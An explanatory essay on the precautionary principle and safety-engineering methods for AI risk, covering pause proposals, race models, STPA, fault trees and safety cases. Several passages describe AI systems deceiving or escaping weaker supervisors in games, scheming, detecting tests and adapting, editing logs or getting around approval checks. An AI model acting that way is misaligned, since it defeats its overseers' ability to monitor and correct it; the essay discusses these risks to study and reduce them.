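The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. He rejects the strong form because, he writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), it leads in "no directions at all". Every option, including restraint, carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all.

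Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, discusses arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have caused more than 100 deaths a year, so a stricter one seemed the precautionary choice. But the stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Poorer people tend to be less healthy, and on some estimates spending that much on regulation could lead to as many as 30 deaths. Higher water bills might also have pushed people towards private wells with more arsenic. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk to health could neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time.

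The usual reply is that this objection applies to a version of precaution few people hold. Most supporters of precaution limit it to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That reply seems right, and it weakens the objection for AI if building AI is the only plausible route to extinction. The objection still applies to anyone who demands proof that AI is safe without asking what a long delay would do to people's health or security.

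In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also offers a narrower principle, which calls for precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss should matter. Another is that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. He also distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not assign them probabilities.

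### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a very powerful AI system now or make it wait ten years. The payoffs below are invented, and zero stands for the world as it is.

| | AI is controllable | AI is uncontrollable, and waiting prevents disaster | AI is uncontrollable, and a rival builds it anyway | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
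| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait | 40 | 0 | −1,010 | −1,010 | 60 |

If AI is controllable, a country that waits gets some of the benefits, but late. If a rival builds an uncontrollable system, the disaster happens whether or not the country waited, and waiting also means it loses a few years of benefits beforehand.

An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the probabilities of the three situations are 96%, 3% and 1%, building now is worth 96 − 30 − 10 = 56 and waiting is worth 38.4 + 0 − 10.1 = 28.3, so the government should build. If they are 85%, 10% and 5%, building is worth −65 and waiting is worth −16.5, so the government should wait.

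Under maximin, the government ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means building now, because the worst outcome is −1,000 if it builds and −1,010 if it waits. Without the rival, the worst outcome of waiting would be 0, so the government would wait.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities. Regret is the gap, in each situation, between what an option yields and what the better option would have yielded. A government that builds now could have a regret of 1,000, if waiting would have prevented the disaster, while one that waits could have a regret of at most 60, if AI turns out to be controllable. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting, even with the first set of probabilities, when expected value and maximin both favour building.

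Maximin, the rule most often linked with precaution, can recommend the reckless option. It does so here because it compares only the worst outcomes, so a difference of 10 between two disasters decides the choice, and a difference of 1,000 elsewhere in the table is ignored. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example from Sven Ove Hansson. A lake may be dying, and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink there. Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because adding the chemical could leave them with both a dead lake and harmed animals. Under minimax regret, they should add the chemical. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up.

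Expected value depends on probabilities that, for AI, nobody can estimate reliably. When people at least know the range, Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests finding the probability at which the decision would change and checking whether the whole range lies on one side of it. If the chance of the rival's disaster stays at 1%, waiting becomes the better choice in the table when the chance of a preventable disaster passes about 5.6%. Forecasts of catastrophe run from below 1% to far above 10%, so they fall on both sides of that threshold. If the preventable disaster were ten times worse, the threshold would drop to about 0.6%.

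Sunstein also discusses when maximin makes sense. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, would use it only if the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, the threat is realistic and people care little about the gains they would give up. The last condition fits AI badly. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He adds that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend so much on preventing one that it had nothing left for ordinary dangers, including some that were 90% likely. Yet Sunstein, the precautionary principle's best-known critic, ends by accepting strong protective measures when the catastrophe is genuine, the probabilities are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if "we end up taking too many precautions."

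### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) restrict precaution to harms that would spread through a whole system and could never be undone, which they call ruin. Their example is a gambler who loses his fortune and so can't return to the game.

Suppose each trial carries a chance p of ruin. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin somewhere along the way is

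1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 50 trials is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. Even at one in ten thousand per trial, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 7,000 trials. People can therefore take a series of risks that each look acceptable but add up to one that none of them would have agreed to. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

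The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that p never changes. Both assumptions are doubtful when each trial is the release of a more capable AI model. The 1% risk might reflect uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether a certain method of control works at all. The models would then all be safe or all be unsafe, and the total risk could stay near 1% after 50 releases. If developers learned enough to halve the risk with each release, the total would never go much above 2%, however many models they released.

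The formula can also understate the risk. Suppose the chance of ruin is 0.01% for the first generation of models and doubles with each new one. Over ten generations, the total is about 10%, and roughly half of it comes from the last generation, so a clean record over the early generations would offer very little reassurance.

The calculation is a good reason not to judge each release entirely by itself, but it can't show that AI will ruin anyone. The paper's own example is also a reason to be careful with this kind of argument. The paper called for severe limits on genetically modified crops, and ten years later Sunstein thought that arguments for precaution based on those crops looked "badly out of date".

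### What campaigners have asked for

The best-known precautionary demand about AI is the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be verifiable and include "all key actors", and for a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

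During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing the work. This would hold developers to the standard of proof that prosecutors must meet in criminal trials, which is a demanding version of the strong precautionary principle. But the letter's footnote on the phrase cites a much milder precedent, the OECD's AI principles, which require that systems do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A new car can meet the OECD's standard even though some cars will predictably kill people. A laboratory trying to comply with the letter would not have known which standard to aim for.

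The institute went further on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which now has about 134,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the early signatories. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

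Signatories disagree about what they signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Both readings fit the text, because the prohibition is a safety requirement if developers can meet its conditions within a few years and a permanent ban if they never can.

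The statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, but the signatories don't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how many could dissent. The statement also requires public buy-in, which is a separate condition because people could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, but someone who wants regulation, or has no opinion, might still want their country to build it first.

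Other campaigners want government approval before release, as with new medicines, and some lawmakers have put this into bills. The burden of proof would again fall on the developer, which would supply evidence for a regulator to judge. This is easier to administer than a worldwide consensus, because a named official makes the decision and a court can review it. But it comes too late if a model does damage inside the laboratory before anyone applies to release it. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) wants "clear evidence that the systems are safe" earlier, before researchers create AI that rapidly improves itself.

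*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a philosophical paper about the long-term value of general intelligence, takes a similar position on AGI. It treats the precautionary principle as "a guide to the allocation of burden of proof, not an absolute prohibition". The distinction is fair only if developers have a realistic way to meet that burden.

### What waiting costs

People who want AI sooner point out that delay also causes deaths. Sunstein gives the example of the "drug lag", in which longer testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but some people die waiting for a treatment that works. Anyone who expects advanced AI to speed up medical research should expect a long pause to cause deaths in the same way.

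Ralston accepts that AI will save lives, but thinks developers can achieve this with specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and by spreading existing technology. Waiting would then do less harm. How much less depends on whether specialized systems can make most of the discoveries that general ones would, which nobody knows.

A better reply relies on the difference between a delay and a permanent loss. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. A government that pauses AI development can resume it next year, but losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent. The deaths of patients during a pause would also be irreversible, but humanity could still correct the policy.

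A pause is worthwhile only if people learn something during it. Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023, that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them, is therefore serious. Supporters of a new pause should say what they expect to learn. The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban, which gives up the option to build later. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, takes roughly this position. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral US ban.

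### Rivals who do not stop

If one country or company stops and another carries on, the world may get the same dangerous system from a less careful developer. The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race the size of the danger may make no difference to whether the competitors stop.

Tan models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. If it goes wrong, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. When each player compares going first with going second, the harm from the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving only the prize for winning. The rival column of the table above works the same way. Building yields −1,000 and waiting −1,010, and if the disaster were ten times worse, the gap would still be 10. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the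 "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan thinks smaller disasters would not stop such a race either, because the winner would still take everything. That gives some support to the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

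Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the runner-up gets almost nothing and that one player's restraint does nothing to reduce the shared danger. If stopping would slow the rival down, or would mean one dangerous system instead of two, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the decision, and fear of it can hold players back. Timing also matters. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan describes, players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

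Tan proposes holding developers liable for the harm they cause and requiring the winner to share the prize. Nobody can sue after an extinction, but Tan argues that a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be limited or total, so the fear of paying for a limited one should discourage both. The threat of liability might work on a company that expects to be sued, but it would do much less to restrain a government.

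The objection is strongest against one country stopping alone. It has less force against the pause letter or the Statement on Superintelligence, because their signatories did not ask for that. But both proposals need a verifiable agreement, and without one a careful country may accept the drawbacks of waiting and gain very little safety. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that there are bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain, but two national laws would still leave out China.

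### Tiny probabilities

Taleb and colleagues go further than the ruin formula, arguing that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit.

This reasoning proves too much, because it gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction the same weight as a one-in-ten chance. Both have an infinite expected loss. Waiting also carries some chance of extinction, since advanced AI might have helped people survive an engineered pandemic or an asteroid. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, which is the paralysis Sunstein described. Treating the loss as finite but enormous only partly helps. Someone who expects 10¹⁶ future people would treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and so would have to take even far-fetched scenarios seriously.

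Supporters of precaution usually defend it with Gardiner's condition that a threat must be realistic. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a rough judgement of its probability. Supporters therefore need some estimate of probability, even if it isn't exact.

In practice, this objection works better against the infinite-cost argument than against precaution about AI. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 260, while Sunstein's example of an ordinary, measurable risk of death is one in 100,000. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure can argue for costly precautions with a finite expected-value calculation.

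### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, who popularized the charge of "technopanic", defends the opposite default in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission. Critics who want to stop a technology should have to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and society should deal with other problems as they appear. His main example is the commercial internet, which American governments mostly left alone in the 1990s. Nobody needed a licence to open an online shop or a search engine, and no regulator could have predicted which would turn out to be useful.

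Thierer's argument is about safety as well as profit. People often make technology safer by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and a regulator who forbids the trial stops them from learning this way. Sunstein's example of patients waiting for new medicines probably supports this argument, since delay can also harm people.

Taleb and colleagues answer that learning from a disaster works only if someone survives it. That argument applies well to systems that could escape human control, but not to most AI products. A company can use early complaints to correct a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. It would be reasonable to let people release ordinary products freely and demand evidence in advance only for systems that might cause irreversible harm. But the same general-purpose model can belong to both groups, because a company may sell a tax adviser built on a model that can also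 break into computer networks.

Thierer allows restrictions once someone has made a compelling case, so he and the supporters of precaution disagree mainly about who should have to produce the evidence. A practical reason to ask the developers of the most advanced AI is that they can examine a model before its release, while outsiders usually can't. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues more generally that if an activity counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the people who profit from it may deliberately avoid looking for problems. Requiring them to show some evidence of safety before they can proceed gives them a reason to look for those problems.

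## Hazard analysis: treating AI as a safety-engineering problem

Safety engineers have decades of practice looking for problems before anyone gets hurt. They start with an outcome nobody wants, work out how a system could reach it, and check what would prevent each step. Applied to AI, this means asking what paths could lead to a loss and what would block them, rather than whether AI will kill us. People who disagree completely about p(doom) can still look for such paths together, and a developer can often block one as soon as someone finds it.

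### A deliberate change of tone

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to treat accidents as an ordinary engineering problem. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

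"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its designers never mentioned vases. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop. If it learned its job in offices, it may do something dangerous on a factory floor. Its owners also can't check every item it decides to throw away. None of these five problems requires the robot to be malicious or even especially clever, and researchers could start experiments on them with machines they already had.

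"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is calm in tone, but its authors expected the problems it describes to matter more as systems gained autonomy. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, now warn that humanity could lose control of AI. Someone's use of hazard analysis is therefore weak evidence of how large they think the danger is.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the technical design something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applied three of their categories to real cases to find what such schemes leave out. One likely omission is the organization around the machine, including who reads its reports and who may switch it off.

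### From losses to constraints

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, covers the organization as well as the machine. It treats accidents as failures of control. A system can do harm even when every part works as designed, because the parts can interact badly. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method's stages and definitions.

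Suppose a company runs the software that sends prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies, and lets an AI agent change that software while it is in use. Analysts begin by listing losses, which are harms that people with a stake in the system won't accept. In this case, a wrong dose could injure a patient, medical records could leak, or the company could lose control of its software.

Next they list hazards, such as untested code running in the live system or the agent being able to change things faster than anyone can undo them.

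Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Managers set rules for the engineer on duty, who can approve the agent's changes or halt the agent. The agent sends its changes to the live software, and error logs and reports travel back up. The diagram often reveals a missing feedback path. For example, if the engineer learns about the live software only from the agent's summaries, the engineer depends on the agent for the information needed to supervise it.

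The analysts then ask how each order in the diagram could cause a hazard. STPA gives them four possibilities to check for each order, and an order that fits one of them is called an "unsafe control action".

| | The agent releases a change | The engineer halts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | A known dosing error stays in the live software | The agent goes on deleting records |
| Done when it causes harm | The change removes a check on maximum doses | The agent stops halfway through moving records, and some vanish |
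| Done too early, too late or in the wrong order | The change goes live before the tests finish | The halt comes after the agent has overwritten the backups |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Half the pharmacies get the new version and half keep the old one | The halt ends before anyone has found the fault |

Most people would think of the harmful release without help, but fewer would realize that the emergency stop could also cause harm. With the four prompts, analysts have to consider that possibility.

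For each unsafe action, the analysts write scenarios that explain why it might happen. The engineer may fail to halt the agent because she has approved 200 harmless changes that day and no longer reads them closely. The alarm may depend on a log that the agent can edit. Perhaps nobody on duty at night has permission to press the button. None of these scenarios requires a power-seeking AI, and two result entirely from how the company operates.

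Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that would prevent it. For example, "untested code is running" becomes "no code runs in the live system until something other than the agent has tested it". The scenarios add detail, such as the requirement that the agent must be unable to edit the log. Analysts can also add a fallback in case a constraint fails, such as cutting off the agent's access if nobody can restore the old version within five minutes.

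A constraint is more effective when the system enforces it than when the agent is only told to obey it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with information flow control, a security technique that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden routes. The prescription software could then block any deletion triggered by text from a customer's message, whatever the agent had concluded from reading it.

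### STPA at AI companies

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They based this company mainly on what real companies have published. One of the eight hazards they identify is that the safeguards don't match the abilities of the model in use. This can happen without an obvious mistake if the company installs a more capable model and keeps its old safeguards.

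Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in the published safety frameworks and related documents, and listed about 50 points that were missing or doubtful. The documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, though a monitoring delay of 30 minutes may be too long for an agent that works quickly. More surprisingly, the documents name someone who can extend an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who can cut it back, although Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have such a person. They also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They rightly consider this normal for such methods, but it means that the quality of an STPA report depends on the people who wrote it.

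Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. According to Google, finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Industry practitioners had mixed first reactions. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies in the summer of 2022. The interviewer explained STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part can fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

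The practitioners liked the structure of both methods but doubted that either would suit a model with no fixed use. They also pointed out that companies reward product teams for launching products. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The explanation of each method took about five minutes and the practitioners weren't safety engineers, so the study is better evidence about engineering culture in 2022 than about the methods.

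Mylius hopes that language models will take over much of the work of hazard analysis, but the tools that use them then need analysing too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report released with known errors.

### Fault trees

A fault tree can include probabilities, which STPA deliberately leaves out. The analyst writes a loss at the top and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. If events A and B are independent, the probability is P(A)P(B) at an AND gate and P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) at an OR gate, where the subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both happen.

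The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance each year that the prescription company's agent writes a change that would corrupt doses. The automated tests miss such a change with probability 0.05, and the human reviewer misses it with probability 0.2. Patients get wrong doses only if all three things happen, so the yearly probability is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001.

This assumes that the tests and the reviewer fail independently. They may not, if the agent writes both the tests and the summary that the reviewer reads. Suppose there is a 0.03 chance that a single misunderstanding by the agent defeats both safeguards. The probability becomes

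0.1 × (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.004.

The risk is now four times as large, and about three quarters of it comes from the common cause. If the company made its tests ten times better, the first calculation would give 0.0001, but the second would still give about 0.003. The company would do better to have someone else write the tests. The same applies to any AI developer that uses copies of one model both to write code and to check it.

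An event tree traces similar events in the opposite direction. It starts from the agent's bad change and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and thresholds

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers combine many such trees to estimate how often a whole plant or aircraft will suffer a serious loss and how bad it will be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system.

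In January 1979, the American nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of that study's summary because reviewers had found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study's account of what could go wrong proved more useful than its overall risk estimates, because it had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator errors, both of which contributed to the accident.

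A calculated risk also needs to be compared with a risk threshold, the level above which an activity may not go ahead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites an aviation standard under which a catastrophic failure must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the American limit for damage to a reactor's core as one in 10,000 per year. If 400 reactors each just met that limit, core damage would still occur about once every 25 years on average.

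Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for losing control of AI, and even optimistic forecasts might not meet one. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or roughly one in 20,000 per year. The nuclear limit for core damage at a single reactor is only twice that rate, although core damage may not kill anyone.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a test shows that a model has some dangerous ability, the company adds safeguards. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that this doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, which is to draw red lines, as treaties do for chemical weapons. A red line doesn't depend on a probability, which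 helps when nobody can supply one, but someone still has to decide when a company has crossed it.

### Putting numbers on AI

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate in bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI lacks the failure records needed for exact figures. Assessors look for hazards by considering what a system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do and which parts of society it could affect. They imagine one of these at its highest plausible level, keep the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible.

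Assessors also look separately for harms from an AI's incompetence and from its competence. The prescription agent might misread a dose, or it might find a way around the approval system. Standard tests are better at catching the misread dose, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms.

Murray and colleagues produced estimates, though for cyberattacks by people using AI and not for loss of control. They modeled nine kinds of attack. In each model, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the harm per success. To estimate how AI changes these factors, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The nine gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, then discussed and revised them.

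For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. AI appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the ransomware scenario, where they could compare human and simulated experts, the humans sometimes predicted an increase more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities and differed mainly on quantities, such as the number of attackers. One human expert estimated the risk with AI at a third of the risk without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

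The nine models rely on expert estimates because historical data are scarce, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes their method. Cyberattacks are still easier to model than loss of control, because defenders have recorded attackers' techniques for decades. Carlucci and colleagues think every stage of such a calculation fails for loss of control. There is no established way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no catastrophe has happened that could supply a rate, and tests of models' tendencies are still immature. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a coherent scenario as necessary for sound numbers. By that standard, most attempts to quantify loss of control have been premature.

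*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to make up for the lack of data with simulations. It scores models on several factors and multiplies the scores, so a very low score on any one factor gives a low total. The researchers then ran simulated long tasks in contained environments to see whether the total predicted failures. The correlation was 0.57, so the total accounted for about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, though the two were similarly capable. This is useful for comparing models, but a total that predicts simulated failures may not predict real ones.

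### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, call this probability the Compton constant. In a story that they admit is apocryphal, the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues estimated that the first nuclear test had less than a three in 100,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere, and Compton supported the test on that basis.

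To work towards such a number, Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. They fitted curves to the results and projected how well a weaker model could supervise a much stronger one, if necessary through a chain of increasingly strong models. For one large gap in ability, the projected success rate ranged from about 9% in the worst game to 52% in the best. Even 52% isn't reassuring, because a supervisor guessing at random would win that game half the time.

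If developers have to repeat this kind of supervision at regular intervals, and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the danger builds up as it does in the argument from ruin. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%. If each round fails with probability p and the rounds are τ years apart, the half-life is

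τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

With one round a year, a Compton constant of 1% gives a half-life of about 69 years, and a constant of 10% gives about six and a half years. Holding rounds half as often would double the half-life, so a government could gain time by slowing the pace even if nobody knew how to reduce the constant.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the projected failure rates in three of the four games, but the games can't support a figure of 90%. Engels and colleagues write that their method would estimate the real probability only after researchers had tried it in more realistic settings. They also point out that they prompted the models to deceive, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

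The comparison with Compton also makes the AI calculation seem more reliable than it is. Physicists could use tested physics to compare the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the burning air would lose as radiation. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, nobody has a tested theory of superintelligence. Tegmark makes a better argument when he tells PC Gamer that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He wants several of them to use an agreed method. Their first answers would probably be poor, but they would have to state their assumptions, which critics could then challenge.

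### Safety cases

A developer that bears the burden of proof can try to meet it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The prescription company might claim that its agent is safe enough to change the software during office hours with a reviewer present. It would support this with narrower claims, for example that the tests catch nearly all dangerous changes and that the engineer can restore the old version within five minutes. It would attach trial results to each of these claims.

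A regulator can then see what to question, which is much better than a general assurance. But Wisakanto and colleagues identify two weaknesses. The company has a reason to define the use narrowly, and a safety case that covers only office hours doesn't apply once someone lets the agent run overnight. A single false claim can also defeat the argument. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%.

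Mylius adds that a safety case can't give high assurance unless someone has looked for hazards systematically, because otherwise nobody knows which hazards it omits. He also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases. They would need very strong security and would have to rule out that a model was scheming (hiding its real aims). If Greenblatt is right, a company required to produce such a case before going ahead would have to stop.

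### False precision and other limits

A figure such as "0.004" in a report often comes from multiplying several people's guesses, though readers may assume an engineer measured it. If each of the three probabilities in the simple fault tree above could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true answer could be anywhere from about one in 27,000 to one in 37. A single figure of one in a thousand hides that range, and a manager who wants to launch the product has little reason to ask about it. Scoring systems such as FMEA can also mislead, because a failure that could kill people may get the same score as a more common but minor nuisance.

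Records of failures would reduce the guesswork in these estimates, but a record without failures proves less than people expect. When something has worked n times without failing, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent that has made 10,000 safe changes might still cause a disaster roughly once in every 3,300. The company would need three billion hours without a catastrophe to show by testing alone that its agent met the aviation standard. Aircraft makers avoid this by combining the known failure rates of parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts in the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence that safeguards work "severely limited", so a real company might not know where to get the 0.05 and the 0.2.

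Unlike a worn valve, an AI system can also behave differently during tests. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. In a fault tree, this would be an especially serious common cause of failure, because it could make every safeguard look better than it is, and all of them might then fail at once. More testing wouldn't help unless testers could make the tests indistinguishable from ordinary work.

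A risk estimate covers only the hazards that analysts have listed. Checklists and taxonomies help them find more, but don't show how many remain. Even a test can turn out to be a hazard, as the cybersecurity tests of summer 2026 did. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous margin for unknown hazards, though nobody can calculate how large it should be.

Defenders of numbers can reasonably answer most of these objections. Murray and colleagues argue that written figures still help experts see where they disagree. Comparisons can also hold when errors make the total unreliable. The prescription company should deal with the common cause first, even if every number in the tree is somewhat wrong. The false-precision objection is therefore much stronger against someone who uses a single total to declare that a system is safe, or that it will probably destroy humanity, than against engineers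 who use the same model to decide what to fix next.

Hazard analysis also has a limit that better data wouldn't remove. Rismani and colleagues note that methods such as STPA can't determine whether a technology is good for society. Engineers could make a superintelligence project safer at every step without asking whether anyone should run it.

### Borrowed vocabulary

Critics complain that AI companies use the language of safety engineering without doing the engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on a hazard analysis of OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, has made this criticism since at least 2023. She objects to treating "safety" as a synonym for "alignment", because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be dangerous. In 2025 she and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and some AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean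 replacing established methods and terms with vague ones that allow lower standards.

The charge has a good deal of support. Mylius examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts the safety norms of high-stakes industries with the "move fast and break things" habits that AI developers adopted from consumer software, where a failure usually just annoys people.

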